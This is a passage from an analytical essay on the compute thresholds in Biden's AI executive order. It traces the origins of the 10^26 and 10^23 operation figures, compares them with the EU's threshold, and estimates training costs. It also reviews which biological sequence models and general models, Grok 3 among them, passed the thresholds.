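The number was circulating months before Biden signed the order. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper that Markus Anderljung and colleagues published in July 2023, suggested it in three places. They proposed that regulators could begin by looking at models trained with a very large amount of compute. In a footnote, they suggested that this might be "more than any model that has been trained to date" and added that, according to estimates, 10^26 operations would meet this criterion. This is the closest the early proposals come to deriving the number, and like the officials' explanation, it starts from the size of existing models.

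An appendix gave two other options for using 10^26. One was to treat any foundation model above it as potentially having dangerous capabilities. The other was to exempt every model below it, so that small companies and academics would know they had no obligations. Biden's order used the same number for both purposes, although exempting models below it requires confidence that they are safe, while treating models above it as potentially dangerous requires only reasonable suspicion.

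Anderljung and colleagues offered 10^26 as an example, introducing it with "for example" in one place and "say" in another. They wrote that they had no definite recommendation and warned that their definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for regulation. They also admitted that nobody had a rigorous way to tell before training whether a model would be dangerous. No one in 2023 could therefore have calculated the number of operations at which a model becomes dangerous.

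Jeff Alstott proposed the number to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, six weeks before the order, in the testimony *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023). Alstott, a senior information scientist at the research organisation RAND, had previously worked at the White House on technology and national security. The testimony proposed that developers of powerful AI be required to protect their models from theft, and that this duty could start at more than 10^26 operations, "several times larger than any AI system made before". Alstott also recommended that owners of large computing clusters report them to the government, which the order later required.

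### RAND's part in the drafting

RAND helped the White House draft the order, but accounts differ on how much. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, called RAND's role "outsized", especially in section 4, which contains the reporting duty, in a letter to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The letter relied heavily on a December 2023 Politico article, which reported that RAND's senior information scientist and other staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts. Alstott had given his title as senior information scientist at the September hearing.

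RAND described its role more modestly. According to Cruz, Matheny acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order, and a RAND spokesperson later described that help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz thought the spokesperson was trying to play down RAND's work. But both accounts could be true, because RAND could have made its initial recommendations as draft text, which the White House could then keep or rewrite.

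Cruz also wrote that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations in Alstott's testimony. The order addresses many of the same issues, but often with weaker requirements. Alstott wanted developers to maintain security around their models, whereas the order only made them report what security they had. Alstott also wanted independent assessments of frontier models, with the possibility of holding back those that were not safe enough, but section 4.2(a) contains no such power. The cluster provision was also looser. Alstott gave the example of more than 10,000 advanced chips, while Tim Fist calculated in the CNAS commentary that the order's threshold corresponded to around 50,000.

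Cruz's larger complaint was about motive. He argued that the order would protect established AI companies. Matheny was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the AI company, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023, partly for work on AI risk. Those ties were a fair reason to ask RAND what it had contributed. But the threshold itself is poor evidence of favouritism, because it put the duty on the few companies that could afford the largest training runs and spared their smaller competitors.

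None of this shows who chose 10^26. RAND staff may have written it into a draft, since Alstott had just recommended it to the Senate. But someone in the White House could have taken it from the July paper, or picked it as a round number above GPT-4's training compute.

### Setting the threshold above, at or below the frontier

The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 operations, below the compute used to train the largest models of the time, whereas the US threshold was above it. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), a paper critical of rules that focus on models, collected estimates of training compute that show this difference. Its figures for companies that keep their training details secret are outsiders' estimates.

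| Model | Estimated training operations | Share of the US threshold | Above the EU threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 50% | Yes |
| GPT-4 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 22% | Yes |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6% | No |
| Claude 2 | 3.9 × 10^24 | 4% | No |
| Falcon 180B | 3.8 × 10^24 | 4% | No |

The argument for setting the threshold above the compute used to train the largest existing models is that people already have experience with those models. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the models then in use did not appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety, but that regulators would be prudent to assume the next generation could. California state senator Scott Wiener defended his bill's use of 10^26 on similar grounds. In a letter quoted by ABC News, he wrote that the threshold excluded many models known to "lack the ability to cause critical harm",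 and that developers had already tested the public ones for hazardous capabilities.

Alstott's testimony contains a serious objection to this argument, although Alstott did not raise it as one. Alstott told the senators that existing models were "already capable of assisting nonstate actors with biological attacks" that would cause pandemics. If that was true in September 2023, a threshold several times above every existing model is hard to defend, because it would have left known dangers unreported. The threshold makes sense if NTIA was right in finding, in 2024, that models added nothing to freely available information about such weapons.

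If the order had set the threshold at the frontier, about 2 × 10^25 operations, whether GPT-4 was covered would have depended on details that outsiders could not have checked, such as how OpenAI counted recomputed operations. The actual threshold was about five times as high, so such details did not matter for any model in use.

A threshold below the frontier gives officials something to examine immediately, but it also covers more companies, including some whose models are well behind the best. A tenfold increase in training compute takes about 3.3 doublings, so an American threshold of 10^25 operations instead of 10^26 would have covered models of a given rank about 20 months sooner at Epoch's rate of growth, or 33 months sooner at Scharre's.

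Oddly, the EU attached heavier duties to its lower threshold. Developers of models above 10^25 operations have to assess and reduce risks, test their models, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, whereas the US order mostly required developers to answer questions. One might expect the lighter duty to have the lower threshold, because little is lost when it falls on a harmless model. The US government could have used 10^25 for its reports without adding much burden, and officials did not publicly explain why they preferred a number that no existing model reached.

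### What the two thresholds cost in 2024

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, converted both thresholds into dollars in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024). Clark assumed that a developer rented Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour and trained with 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 can perform at about 2,000 trillion operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, each chip does 8 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or 2.88 × 10^18 an hour. Then:

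10^26 ÷ (2.88 × 10^18) ≈ 34.7 million chip-hours

34.7 million × $2 ≈ $69 million

Clark multiplied this by 1.5 to allow for bugs and hardware failures, which gave about $104 million for 10^26 operations and $10.4 million for 10^25.

The result is sensitive to these assumptions. An H100 runs at about half the speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so a developer using that format would have paid roughly $208 million. Clark also estimated the cost with the older A100, assuming 80 cents an hour, 16-bit arithmetic and 60 per cent utilisation, and got $119 million before allowing for failures. All these figures cover only chip rental for one training run and exclude salaries, data and earlier experiments.

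Clark's headline figure is consistent with an earlier estimate by Anderljung and colleagues, who put the cost of a run of 10^26 operations at "nearly or more than $100 million in compute alone". They saw the expense as an advantage of a compute threshold, because a company that can afford such a run can usually afford to comply with regulation. BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours of paperwork a year for all new respondents supports this view. Even at $200 an hour, the paperwork would cost $1 million, about one per cent of the cost of a single run.

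Measured in dollars, the American threshold applied to very few companies. Clark thought that hardly any had spent $100 million on one training run, but that many had spent more than $10 million, probably including the French company Mistral. Clark therefore predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it expected. Clark was an executive at a company subject to both sets of rules and so had an interest in the subject, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

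These are March 2024 prices, and a fixed number of operations tends to get cheaper as chips improve. Nvidia's B200, the successor to the H100, performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second. If it rents for $3 an hour and runs at the same utilisation, Clark's method gives about $69 million for 10^26 operations, including the allowance for failures. The actual price depends on the rental market, and a chip shortage can cancel out some of the savings. Over time, though, falling costs allow more companies to reach a threshold that nearly all of them originally could not afford.

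### The charge that the number was arbitrary

*Data-Centric AI Governance* calls 10^26 "an arbitrary FLOPs threshold". The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, whose firm invests in AI startups, also criticised it, asking on a podcast what would happen if 10^26 operations turned out to be "the size of the model you need to, like, cure cancer". ABC News reported that he also objected to limits on "how much math you're allowed to do". Both remarks assume a limit, but the order set none. A company training such a model would have had to tell the government about it but could have continued.

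Sara Hooker, who led the research division of the AI company Cohere, objected more substantially that there was "no clear scientific support" for using such thresholds as a proxy for risk. Her objection is partly about whether compute predicts what a model can do, and it would apply to any number. A narrower complaint is that, even if compute is a reasonable measure, it is unclear why the threshold should be 10^26 operations rather than half or three times as many.

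The officials' aim of excluding GPT-4 but covering its successors partly explains the threshold. It had to be comfortably above 2 × 10^25 operations but low enough for companies to reach within a couple of years. Anything from about 5 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 would have worked, and the only special merit of 10^26 is that it is round and easy to remember. A more precise-looking figure would not have been better justified, since different ways of counting the operations in the same training run can give totals that differ by a third.

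Many good rules use a somewhat arbitrary cutoff. A fixed voting age is easier to apply, and harder to abuse, than a test of each person's judgement, even though nobody becomes fit to vote overnight on their eighteenth birthday. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) makes a general case for "good, not perfect" thresholds when data are scarce. These arguments support choosing a clear line, and a round number within a sensible range. They do not show that the range was right, because officials based it on the size of existing models, not on evidence of what models of a given size could do.

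A fixed threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Henshall that companies might look for ways to get similar performance from less compute, particularly if reporting threatened their trade secrets. The temptation was probably small, since the reporting requirement was light and a company would have had to give up a better model to avoid it.

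The other common defence is that the number was temporary. Biden told Commerce to set its own technical conditions and to update them "as needed on a regular basis", and Scharre cited this instruction in the CNAS commentary to answer worries that the threshold would become outdated. Lawmakers often delegate in this way. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes how Congress can set a general definition and leave an agency to issue and revise a more technical one. The order followed a similar pattern, with the president in place of Congress.

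To update the threshold, Commerce would have had to decide what it was for, which the order left open. If the aim was always to exempt current models and cover the next ones, Commerce would have had to raise the threshold as models grew. At the growth rate that Heim and Koessler give, about fourfold a year, staying five times above the largest model would have meant a threshold of roughly 4 × 10^26 after one year and 1.6 × 10^27 after two. But if the aim was to cover models with dangerous abilities, Commerce would have had to lower it, because better training methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a threshold that would fall by formula as new models did better on standard tests.

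BIS kept the threshold at 10^26 operations in its September 2024 proposal. It believed that virtually every model in use was still below that figure, so it had no reason yet to raise the threshold based on the officials' original aim. The case for lowering it had become stronger, because developers could by then train a more capable model with the same number of operations than when Biden signed the order.

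## The lower threshold for models trained on biological sequence data

The order's lower threshold, 10^23 operations, applied to models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", which records the sequence of units in DNA, RNA and proteins. The order gives no reason for the lower number, but a plausible one is that a threshold of 10^26 would have missed all of these models, which are far smaller than the leading chatbots.

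### What biological sequence models learn

DNA is a chain of four kinds of nucleotide, usually written A, C, G and T. Cells copy stretches of it into RNA, then read the RNA three letters at a time to build proteins, which are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid. The order of the amino acids largely determines how a protein folds, and the protein's shape determines much of what it does.

A biological sequence model learns from these strings of letters by self-supervision, as a language model does from text, but it predicts missing nucleotides or amino acids instead of words. Nearly all the sequences come from living things, and evolution has removed most of the versions that didn't work. A model that predicts the sequences well has therefore learned something about which changes an organism can tolerate.

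Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2025), tested Evo 2, a DNA model built mainly by the non-profit Arc Institute, Stanford University and Nvidia. They changed single letters near the start of thousands of genes and checked how likely the model rated each altered sequence. The rating changed sharply when they altered the three letters that tell a cell where to begin building a protein, although nobody had labelled those letters in the training data. The same method helps predict which mutations in human genes cause disease.

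Other models predict a protein's shape from its sequence, propose new enzymes, estimate whether a drug will bind to its target, or find the stretches of DNA that switch genes on and off. People often adapt a model built for one of these tasks to another. AlphaFold 2, for example, predicts protein shapes, but researchers have adapted it to predict whether changing a single amino acid will disrupt a human protein.

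### Why a smaller model might matter for security

In comments to NIST on its duties under the order, Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024) of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, distinguished two ways AI could make biological attacks worse. It could lower barriers for people without expertise, or it could raise the "ceiling" of harm by helping skilled people design something more dangerous than nature has produced. A chatbot that explains laboratory work mostly lowers barriers. Biological design tools are of little use to a beginner, so the main worry is that they could raise the ceiling.

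The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model fits the worry about helping non-experts better than the worry about helping experts. Its weapons example concerns "non-experts", so a tool that helped only experts would have to qualify under the definition's more general wording. The separate threshold for biological models covered the tools that the example leaves out.

A model specialised in biology can also do more in its field than a chatbot trained with the same number of operations, because all of its training is on biology, while most of the chatbot's is on other subjects. At the time of the order, the largest protein model had been trained with a few times 10^23 operations, about as many as GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. A chatbot trained with that many operations would not have been considered advanced in 2023.

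### Epoch AI's survey of biological models

The best evidence on which models the clause reached is Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, which Nicole Maug, Aidan O'Gara and Tamay Besiroglu published in January 2024. They collected nearly a hundred models from the research literature, benchmark rankings and download sites, and plotted the training compute of 46. More than a dozen were within a factor of ten of the threshold. They identified only one model above it, xTrimoPGLM-100B.

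This is a protein model with 100 billion parameters, trained on one trillion tokens, each standing for an amino acid. By the rule of thumb:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^23 operations

The estimate is six times the threshold, and the hardware provides a rough check on it. The developers used 768 of Nvidia's A100 chips from 18 January to 30 June 2023, about 163 days. At full 16-bit speed, the chips would have performed 3.4 × 10^24 operations in that time, so the estimate implies a low but believable utilisation of about 18 per cent. The developers were still training the model when they described it in July 2023, so the final total may have been higher.

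The developers were Tsinghua University and BioMap Research, a Chinese company, so a US reporting duty would probably not have applied to them. According to Epoch AI's data, no American biological model had passed 10^23 operations when Biden signed the order, and the largest had used somewhat more than 10^22. Whoever chose the lower threshold seems to have set it, like the 10^26 threshold, a little above what American developers had already used.

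Epoch AI also found that the compute used to train biological models had grown by a factor of 8.7 to 10.4 a year over six years. The range depended on whether the researchers excluded the smallest 20, 30 or 40 per cent of each year's models, which would have distorted the trend. Compute for leading AI models of all kinds grew about fivefold a year. At the biological rate, developers would go from 10^22 to 10^23 operations in about a year, so the successors to many models just below the threshold would soon have crossed it.

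Growth has turned out to be slower. In *Announcing our expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), Villalobos and Atanasov, also of Epoch AI, expanded the dataset to more than 360 models and found that growth was rapid from 2017 to 2021 and then slowed markedly. In a companion analysis of the four largest models of each type at any given time, Epoch AI estimated recent growth at about 3.7-fold a year for models that learn from sequences as language models do, and 2.2-fold for specialised models such as AlphaFold. These estimates are uncertain, and the first could be anywhere from two to six and the second from about one to seven. But if they are roughly right, growth had already slowed by the time of the order, and the earlier average hid this because it combined a fast period with a slower one. At 3.7-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 21 months instead of 12.

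### Models that have passed 10^23 since

Several developers have since passed the threshold by a wide margin. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40.3 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single nucleotide:

6 × (4.03 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.25 × 10^24 operations

Brixi and colleagues give the same total and compare it with other models. They list ESM3, a protein model from the American company EvolutionaryScale, at 1.07 × 10^24 operations. ESM3 has 98 billion parameters, and they give its training data as 771 billion tokens. Six times the product of those figures is only 4.5 × 10^23, less than half the listed total, probably because 771 billion is the size of the dataset and EvolutionaryScale trained the model on it more than once. The rule of thumb counts a token each time it is used in training. Using the dataset's size instead could badly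 underestimate a biological model's compute, because good data are scarce and developers often reuse them. Either total puts ESM3 over the threshold.

Basecamp Research announced another such model, EDEN, in January 2026 and said its training took 1.95 × 10^24 operations. *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models*, a paper on how the developers built it, reports that the largest version has 28 billion parameters and that the dataset contains 9.7 trillion nucleotide tokens. The rule of thumb gives 1.6 × 10^24 operations, close to the company's figure. The company called EDEN "comparable in scale to GPT-4 class models" in its announcement, but outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute about eleven times higher.

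| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training operations | Multiple of the 10^23 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 1 | 7 billion | 300 billion | 1.3 × 10^22 | 0.13 |
| Evo 2, smaller version | 6.5 billion | 2.4 trillion | 9.4 × 10^22 | 0.94 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^23 | 6 |
| ESM3 | 98 billion | 771 billion, probably read more than once | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11 |
| EDEN | 28 billion | 9.7 trillion | 1.95 × 10^24 | 20 |
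| Evo 2, largest version | 40.3 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.25 × 10^24 | 23 |

Whether the smaller version of Evo 2 exceeds the threshold depends on whether its parameter count is rounded. Its developers call it a model with seven billion parameters, and with 2.4 trillion tokens that gives 1.008 × 10^23 operations, just over the threshold. But *C3P* (2026), a paper on a rival model, puts the true number of parameters at 6.5 billion, which gives 9.4 × 10^22 operations, just under it.

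EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3 in June 2024, while the order was in force, so it is the clearest example of an American model that the clause should have covered. The Evo 2 paper appeared in February 2025, a month after the revocation, but most of the training must have happened earlier. Evo 2's developers may not have had to report, since the order put the duty on "companies" and the Arc Institute is a non-profit. That wording hardly matters for chatbots, because companies build nearly all the large ones, but it matters a great deal in biology, where universities produce most of the publicly documented models.

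### What "primarily" leaves out

The order does not define "primarily", but the natural reading is more than half. Epoch AI gave Galactica, a science model with 120 billion parameters, as an example of a model this leaves out. Galactica took more than 10^23 operations to train, and its data included large public collections of protein and gene sequences. But most of the data was text, so the lower threshold probably did not apply, and Galactica used far too few operations to meet the general threshold.

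A much larger model could fall into the same gap. Epoch AI estimated that the main public databases held about seven billion distinct protein sequences. At an average of 200 amino acids each, with one token per amino acid, these sequences would make up 1.4 trillion tokens. A general model trained with 10^25 operations typically uses about ten trillion tokens, so a developer could include all of these sequences and biology would still account for only 14 per cent of the data. The training data would not be "primarily" biological, and the model would use only a tenth of the operations needed to reach the general threshold.

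By the rule of thumb, each token takes the same number of operations, whatever it represents. The model in this example would use 14 per cent of its training, or 1.4 × 10^24 operations, on proteins alone. That is 14 times the lower threshold and more than the whole training of ESM3. Epoch AI warned that such a model might match or outperform smaller, purely biological models that had to be reported. It might also do worse, because a model trained on two kinds of data may not learn as much about one of them as a specialist does. But a rule meant to alert officials to powerful biological models should not depend on how much English text a developer adds.

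The word "primarily" also leaves open what to measure. Suppose a developer trains a model on six trillion nucleotides of DNA and four trillion tokens of text. If each nucleotide is one token, as in Evo 2, biology makes up 60 per cent of the tokens. If the developer groups the nucleotides in threes, the same DNA becomes two trillion tokens and its share falls to a third, so the lower threshold may no longer apply to the model.

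A similar problem would arise if a developer took a finished language model and trained it further on proteins alone. Epoch AI's dataset includes a small example, a version of Meta's seven-billion-parameter LLaMA that other researchers fine-tuned on instructions about proteins. If the first stage of training used 5 × 10^24 operations and the second used 2 × 10^23, protein data would account for about four per cent of the total, even though the second stage alone would exceed the threshold.

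The drafters needed a word like "primarily". Without it, the lower threshold would have applied to any chatbot of GPT-3's size whose training data included a few gene sequences. They could have avoided most of the gap it left by counting only the operations used to train on biological sequences, at any point in training. A developer knows roughly how many tokens of each kind it has used, so this calculation would not be much harder than the one the order already required.

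The word "sequence" also limits the clause. Many drug-design tools learn from the structures of small molecules, so the clause would not cover them at any size. One example is MegaSyn, which researchers redirected to generate toxic molecules. NIST's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models*, a request for public advice from October 2024, grouped chemical and biological models together, which is more sensible if the concern is misuse.

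### Whether these models met the order's definition

Suppose a laboratory trains a DNA model with five billion parameters on 3.5 trillion nucleotides. Training takes 1.05 × 10^23 operations, which exceeds the threshold. But five billion parameters is clearly fewer than the "tens of billions" in the definition of a dual-use foundation model, and it is doubtful that DNA alone counts as "broad data". If the reporting requirement had covered only models that met the definition, the laboratory would not have had to report this one.

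The larger models are harder to classify. Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters, is large enough to meet the definition. It was trained on genomes from all the main branches of life and handles many tasks within biology, but whether this counts as a "wide range of contexts" depends on whether one compares it with a single-purpose tool or a chatbot. It would also have to perform well at dangerous tasks or be easy to modify to do so. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and their tests suggest that it is useless for designing human viruses. But they also warn that further task-specific training might get around this precaution. Evo 2's status therefore depends on what counts as "easily" modified, which the order does not define.

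Outside experts treated the 10^23-operation threshold as sufficient on its own, which is also the more likely reading of the order's wording. Epoch AI treated every biological model above the threshold as reportable. So did Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), although they called the models "foundation models".

### The separate survey

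When BIS proposed permanent reporting rules in September 2024, it left these questions for later. The Federal Register notice repeated the 10^23 threshold but said that biological models would "be addressed in a separate survey". The draft regulation itself mentions only 10^26. If BIS had adopted it unchanged, a developer of a biological model trained with 10^24 operations would not have had to send a quarterly notice.

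There is no public sign that BIS ever sent this survey. The notice gave no date for it, and Trump revoked the order four months later. BIS could still have sent it, since it can send a questionnaire directly to a few organisations without announcing it, and the answers would be confidential. The survey of January 2024 may have asked about biological models.

BIS did not explain why it separated the two, but one practical reason is that they involve different kinds of organisation. In the same notice, BIS certified that the rule would not burden small organisations, because reaching the threshold took "vast computing power". That was true of 10^26 operations, which cost about $100 million by Jack Clark's estimate. By the same method, 10^23 operations cost about $100,000 in 2024, though a later figure from Epoch AI implies several hundred thousand dollars. A well-funded university laboratory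 can afford either amount but is unlikely to have a compliance department.

The survey might not have produced much information about risk in any case. The order called for the results of tests that a developer had already run, and few developers of biological models run any. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026), by David Atanasov, Niccolò Zanichelli and Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI, covers 1,196 models, nearly all released since September 2024. Only 2.3 per cent had a documented test for dangerous abilities, and the leading general language models in the sample accounted for two-thirds of those. Excluding those language models, 1.4 per cent had any documented safeguard. The researchers used AI tools for most of the reading behind these figures but checked every reported safeguard by hand. The survey would at least have shown officials which organisations had trained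 large models and how well they protected the weights. The information about protection would often have been irrelevant, because some of the best-known developers, including Evo 2's, publish their weights.

### Does size matter in biology?

The lower threshold was still based on the assumption that the models most worth watching were those trained with the most compute. Many people who study biological AI doubt this. In its 2026 report, Epoch AI explained that it gave training compute less attention than in its work on language models, because progress in biology seemed to depend more on the amount and quality of data. It added that compute "might be even less relevant" to the abilities that matter for misuse. Most of the models in its database had between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. The report was a change of emphasis for Epoch AI, which is best known for tracking compute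 and whose 2024 study had taken the threshold as its starting point.

NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, a review by a security non-profit, found that purpose-built tools still outperformed large foundation models on specific tasks, and noted that the large models struggled with sequences unlike those in their training data. Specialised tools such as AlphaFold need about a tenth of the compute of the largest protein language models, so a compute threshold set for those models will tend to miss the specialised tools.

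*ViroBench* (2026), a set of tests on viral genomes, includes different sizes of the model Evo 2. The smallest has one billion parameters and took about 6 × 10^21 operations to train. The largest took about 375 times as many. When generating short viral genes, both matched the real sequence about 27 per cent of the time. The largest succeeded more often by the benchmark's own standard, but only in 1.4 per cent of attempts, compared with 0.8 per cent for the smallest.

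Missing training data, rather than a weak effect of compute, may explain this result. With four possible letters, guessing at random would give a match of around 25 per cent, so all the versions were close to chance. The developers had deliberately left out many of the viruses that such a benchmark would cover, and a larger model cannot learn more from data it isn't trained on. We can therefore learn more from the result about the importance of data than about what extra compute would do for a model that had those viruses in its training data.

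Laboratory results are more telling because they come from making the designs and testing whether they work. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* reports using Evo 1 and an extended version, Evo 1.5, to design new genes that worked in experiments. Evo 1.5 had 50% more training than Evo 1, for about 1.9 × 10^22 operations in total by the rule of thumb, less than a fifth of the threshold. The order would not have required a report on either model.

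Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026), an update on the model a year after its release, describes a more ambitious case. Researchers fine-tuned Evo models on thousands of genomes from a family of bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria, and then used the models to design new phages. Of the 285 designs they tested, 16 produced working phages. Evo 2 did better than Evo 1, but the institute attributed this mostly to a better architecture, not to more compute. The fine-tuning probably mattered at least as much as either, and it would have added very little to a count of operations.

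There is also evidence that scale helps. Profluent (2025), a protein-design company, announced what it called the first laboratory evidence that larger protein models produce better designs. The evidence came from models with billions of parameters that the company was promoting at the time, so it would be more convincing if other groups repeated the work. xTrimoPGLM-100B beat a protein model with 15 billion parameters on most of the tasks its developers tried. Brixi and colleagues gave models the start of a simple bacterium's genome to continue. Nearly 70 per cent of the genes generated by the largest Evo 2 model resembled known protein families, compared with 18 per cent for Evo 1. The Evo 2 model used about 180 times as much training compute, but it also had different training data and a different design, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from compute.

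Large models also matter because people build on them. About one in five models in Epoch AI's 2026 database is a fine-tuned version of an existing one. A government that tracked the popular base models would know something about hundreds of tools derived from them. But the most popular base by far is ESM-2, a family of protein models from Meta, and even its largest member was trained with fewer than 10^23 operations.

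On this evidence, more compute improves a biological model when the data are good, but compute is a poor guide to which models are dangerous. A small tool fine-tuned on the right data can outperform a far larger one at the relevant task. General models add a further complication because they can now operate specialised tools for their users. SecureBio found in April 2026 that an unreleased general model performed strongly on tasks that included designing proteins with such tools. The small tool and the general model running it could both fall below the order's thresholds, or only the general model could exceed one.

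### Testing for particular abilities

Pannu and colleagues propose testing directly what a biological model can do. Governments have traditionally controlled dangerous biology through lists of named pathogens. Pannu and colleagues argue that such lists are easy to follow but go out of date, and that they suit AI badly because a model may help create something that isn't listed. They would instead test for abilities that biologists already treat as dangerous in laboratory research, beginning with those that could contribute to a pandemic. Before testing, a developer would decide what result was unacceptable and how to respond to it, such as by restricting access.

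Biological models are hard to test for dangerous abilities. They do not answer questions in English, so most tests designed for chatbots are useless. Finding out whether a new sequence works usually means making it in a laboratory, and doing that with a dangerous design creates the risk that the test is supposed to prevent. The US government has asked researchers to develop harmless substitutes, or "peaceful proxy" tests. Evo 2's developers adapted an existing benchmark, which compares a model's predictions with measured effects of mutations. This is safe and cheap, but it measures only one component of a dangerous ability.

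Esvelt and colleagues suggested that NIST set separate capability thresholds for each type of design tool. They also wanted developers to test each model twice, once as released and once after fine-tuning to remove its safeguards, and to keep the weights private if only the fine-tuned version crossed the threshold. They thought the government might run some models itself and check who was using them.

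*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) sorts types of model into risk tiers by their potential for misuse, their accessibility and the severity of the possible consequences. It rates data analysis as a low risk and protein design as a moderate one that increases when the user also has access to DNA synthesis. Training compute isn't among the criteria. Such a scheme would cover small tools that the order missed, but officials would have to judge each case, and two officials might well put the same model in different tiers.

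### Controlling the data

If data limit these models more than compute does, governments could try to control the data. Evo 2 is the best test of whether leaving out dangerous material works. After its developers excluded viruses that infect complex organisms, the model predicted those viruses' genomes poorly, and its ratings of mutations in proteins from human viruses were unrelated to the measured effects. When the developers tried to make it generate human viral proteins, the results were effectively random. The exclusion also removes little data, since viral proteins make up only about two per cent of UniProtKB, one of the main protein databases.

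The main weakness is that anyone with the weights can add the missing data back. The bacteriophage project showed how much a model can gain from fine-tuning on one family of genomes, and Epoch AI warns of the same problem with published weights in general. Leaving data out also hinders legitimate research. A model trained without data on human viruses can't help anyone develop a vaccine against them, and the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in the Biological Sciences* cautions Congress that limits on training data could affect other areas of research in unintended ways.

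Another section of Biden's order commissioned a study of the security risks of using federally held biological data, especially data on pathogens, to train AI. In January 2025, five days before the order was revoked, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of machines that produce such data. In *Commerce Implements New Controls to Address National Security Risks Related to Biotechnology* (2025), BIS justified the rule by citing the risk that biotechnology combined with AI design tools would strengthen the armed forces of "countries of concern". The controls covered two categories of laboratory equipment. According to *BIS Increases Export Controls on Key Biotech Equipment* (2025), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, one category consists of certain mass spectrometers for analysing whole proteins, and BIS chose the equipment because it can generate large, detailed datasets.

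Such controls can do little about sequences already in circulation. The developers of 38 models in Epoch AI's 2026 database had used GISAID, a collection of influenza and coronavirus sequences, and no government can recall every copy. The controls could do more about data that nobody has collected yet. According to Pannu and colleagues, biological models most lack measurements of what sequences do, and laboratories still have to produce most of those measurements one experiment at a time.

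## Which general-purpose models passed 10^26 operations

No publicly released model is known to have passed 10^26 operations by the time Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The first known to have done so, xAI's Grok 3, came out four weeks later. But xAI did most or all of the training while the order was in force, and companies had to report planned runs too. Companies may therefore have had several runs to report before any model passed the threshold. The reports are confidential, so it is hard to establish how many of these runs the government heard about.

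### What BIS knew in 2024

In September 2024, BIS wrote in the Federal Register that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters. For the first statement, it cited *Tracking large-scale AI models*, an April 2024 Epoch AI report by Rahman, Owen and You. They put the largest models at 10^25 operations or more. They also calculated that the top models would pass 10^26 before the end of 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year, which suggested that BIS's statement would soon be out of date.

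BIS's estimate of zero to 15 companies is wide for an agency that had surveyed the industry eight months earlier. BIS may have kept the estimate vague, and cited a public report, because the survey answers were confidential. The answers may also have been too old to show what companies were doing by September. The estimate includes companies that passed only the cluster threshold, so it is not evidence that anyone had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

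The count of zero was probably already too low when the notice appeared. Less than two weeks earlier, Elon Musk's company xAI had switched on Colossus, a cluster in Tennessee with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips (Fortune, 2024). An H100 can theoretically perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 1,979 trillion 8-bit ones. That would put Colossus one per cent below the cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and at nearly double the threshold in 8-bit arithmetic. The order counted operations of any precision, so the higher figure probably applied, and xAI would have had to report the cluster if its network links were fast enough.

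Companies had to report planned runs because the duty applied to training activities, not finished models. Some of the information officials wanted, such as how a company protected training from intruders, is most useful before or during a run. A company could therefore have to report a run that it later cancelled or stopped early, and that never produced a model above the threshold. A company could also train such a model and keep it for internal use, so the government might know about it but the public would not.

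BIS has publicly confirmed only one collection of reports, the survey of January 2024. The answers are confidential under the Defense Production Act, so outsiders cannot tell which companies described a run above 10^26 operations. If a company first planned such a run in the summer of 2024, BIS would have learned of it only if it asked again or the company volunteered the information.

### When xAI trained Grok 3

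Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok 3 as the first model in its data above 10^26 operations. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 4.6 × 10^26. xAI released the model in February 2025 and had no duty under the order after 20 January of that year.

xAI trained the model on Colossus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Grok 3 is now available, beats ChatGPT in some benchmarks* (2025). In early January 2025, Musk wrote on X that pre-training was complete and had taken ten times as much compute as Grok 2, a statement reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. Epoch AI gives about 100 days as the typical length of runs like this one. If xAI started as soon as Colossus was running, it would have finished around the middle of December.

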